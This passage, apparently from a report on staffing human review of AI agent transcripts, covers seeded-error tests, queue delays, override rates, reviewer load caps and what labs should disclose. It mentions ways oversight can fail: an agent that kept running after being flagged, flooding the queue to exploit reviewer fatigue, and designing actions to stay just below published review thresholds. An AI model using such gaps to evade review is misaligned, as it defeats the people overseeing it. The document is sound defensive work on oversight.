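AI reviewers can also do work that no team of people could. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched the transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Reading those at 20 minutes each would have kept nearly 3,000 people busy for a year. Yet Anthropic didn't find an incident from January until August. Several months without a reported incident therefore don't prove that a lab's AI reviewers are catching everything, so the lab has to keep the random sample permanently.

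### Signs that the estimate is failing

An estimate that is right at first can be wrong within a few months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking, among other things, how long items have waited in the approval queue, how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they override the AI system (reject or reverse what it did) and how many seeded errors they catch. Each of these can change for a harmless reason, so the lab has to check why it changed before acting.

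| Sign | Possible harmless reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review fall | Sessions are shorter, or the tools are better | Have other people repeat a sample of reviews at full length and compare what they find |
| The oldest items in the queue get older | A single burst of flags | Slow the agents down, and hire if the queue is still ageing a month later |
| Overrides almost stop | The agents make fewer mistakes | Compare overrides with the fault rate that careful rereading finds |
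| Reviewers miss more seeded errors | The new seeded errors are harder | Reuse some old ones; if reviewers miss those too, cut the load per person and time the reviews again |

Falling minutes per reading are the easiest sign to misread, because they look like efficiency. If the time for each high-risk reading drops from 60 to 45 minutes, the formula's staffing estimate falls by 125 people. Before cutting jobs, the lab should check that reviewers still catch as many seeded errors as they did at 60 minutes.

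Queue age should run until someone has fixed the problem. Pistillo and colleagues split the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, which a lab would have missed if it recorded only the time from flag to review.

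Ghanem says that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. Counting objections can show this problem in the team but not in an individual. With the fault and detection rates above, reviewers should object to about six high-risk sessions in 1,000, or about 60 a week across the team. If the weekly count falls to five, something has changed. But one reviewer reads only about 24 high-risk sessions a week, so even a careful reviewer would go seven weeks between objections on average.

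Seeded errors have the same limit. If one high-risk reading in 50 contains a seeded error, the team sees 200 a week, enough to notice a ten-point drop in the detection rate from one week to the next. But a single reviewer would need about four years to see a hundred. These extra readings take 200 hours a week, so the lab should add ten people to the 537.

The lab can't tell from seeded errors alone whether reviewers are overloaded or the errors are hard to catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people examine past cases with as much time as they need, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. If the extra time makes no difference, adding reviewers won't help, and the lab needs better tools or reviewers who know the subject better.

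### A limit on each reviewer's load

The lab also needs a rule for weeks when the work exceeds the estimate. Otherwise the reviewers will keep up by reading faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends one such rule, a maximum load per reviewer and tier. When the load goes over that maximum, the lab must slow or pause agents or add reviewers.

In this lab, a sensible limit might be five high-risk readings a day for each reviewer. About 410 people are at work on that tier in an average week, so they can read 5,125 sessions twice. Suppose 6,000 arrive one week. The team leaves 875 unread, and at the normal rate of 5,000 a week it would need seven weeks to catch up. If the lab pauses enough low-priority agents to bring new high-risk sessions down to 4,500 a week, the team catches up in about a week and a half.

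Such weeks can be common even when a team can handle the average load. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated how many transactions people would have to review under a policy for automating fraud checks. In one data set the average was 46 per cent, but the share exceeded 50 per cent in about four periods out of ten. A team able to review half of the transactions would have looked adequately staffed judging by the average, but would have fallen short in those periods.

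Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With 125 proposed actions, the safest policy limited review to 64 per cent of them, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer had to check all 125, 57 per cent got through. This fatigue would also help an attacker who floods the queue.

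Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no people took part. The result therefore can't show that five readings a day is the right limit. The lab can look for its own limit by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch in their first and last readings of the day.

The limit should apply to actual hours spent as well as the number of sessions. Naito notes that a cap based on estimated load needs a margin for errors in the estimate. If high-risk readings take 75 minutes, a limit of five a day commits each reviewer to more than six hours of reading instead of five. Naito also warns that any way around a cap needs its own capacity. For example, if managers can exempt urgent sessions but only one person can approve exemptions, a second queue will form for that person's approval.

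The lab should also write down in advance who may raise the limit and what evidence about detection they need.

### What an outsider would need

To repeat the calculation, an outsider would need the following figures for each tier:

1. the rule that puts a session in the tier, what counts as one session, and how many there were
2. the share that people read, how many people read each one, and whether the lab chose them at random or because a monitor flagged them
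3. the average minutes per reading, how much they vary, and how the lab measured them
4. the number of sessions that an AI reviewer cleared without a person, and what people found when they sampled those

For the team as a whole, the lab would also have to report the number of reviewers it employs (excluding people who grade answers for training), the share of their paid time spent reviewing, and the uplift. These are enough to reproduce the 537. To judge whether 537 people do any good, the outsider also needs the detection rate for each kind of seeded error, the three delays, and how often the load went over the limit.

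No lab publishes all of this. Anthropic has disclosed the number of transcripts its monitors flag and the number that people read, but not the total volume, which Pistillo and colleagues estimated at 50 to 100 million a week. The time each reading takes would matter just as much. At ten minutes each, the 50 weekly readings are about a day's work for one person, but at three hours each they would take seven or eight people.

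There is even less evidence on the human reviewers. Outside testers have planted faults to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors miss, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers. They want labs to report the share of planted faults that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Other fields already run similar tests. American airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

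Chatrath and colleagues' deployment profile is a useful format. It lists the oversight policy, the reliability it achieved, the amount of human review, the cost and the assumptions behind these figures. It also gives the lowest share of reviewed cases that people must get right for the system to meet its target, which an outsider can compare with the lab's own tests of its reviewers.

If a lab published everything, anyone could read the exact tier rules and review rates and design an action to stay just below them. The lab could instead publish totals and show the rules only to a regulator or an auditor. Pistillo and colleagues likewise allow for confidential reports to government, checked by independent assessors. They add that voluntary access may not be enough, because in the most extensive outside assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

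An outsider could catch a contradiction from the totals alone. Suppose the hypothetical lab reports the sessions, review rates and minutes in the first table but employs 300 reviewers, who can supply about 6,000 reviewer-hours a week. The routine and elevated tiers require 728 of those hours. In the remaining time, reviewers must either spend about 32 minutes on each high-risk reading instead of 60 or skip nearly half of those readings.
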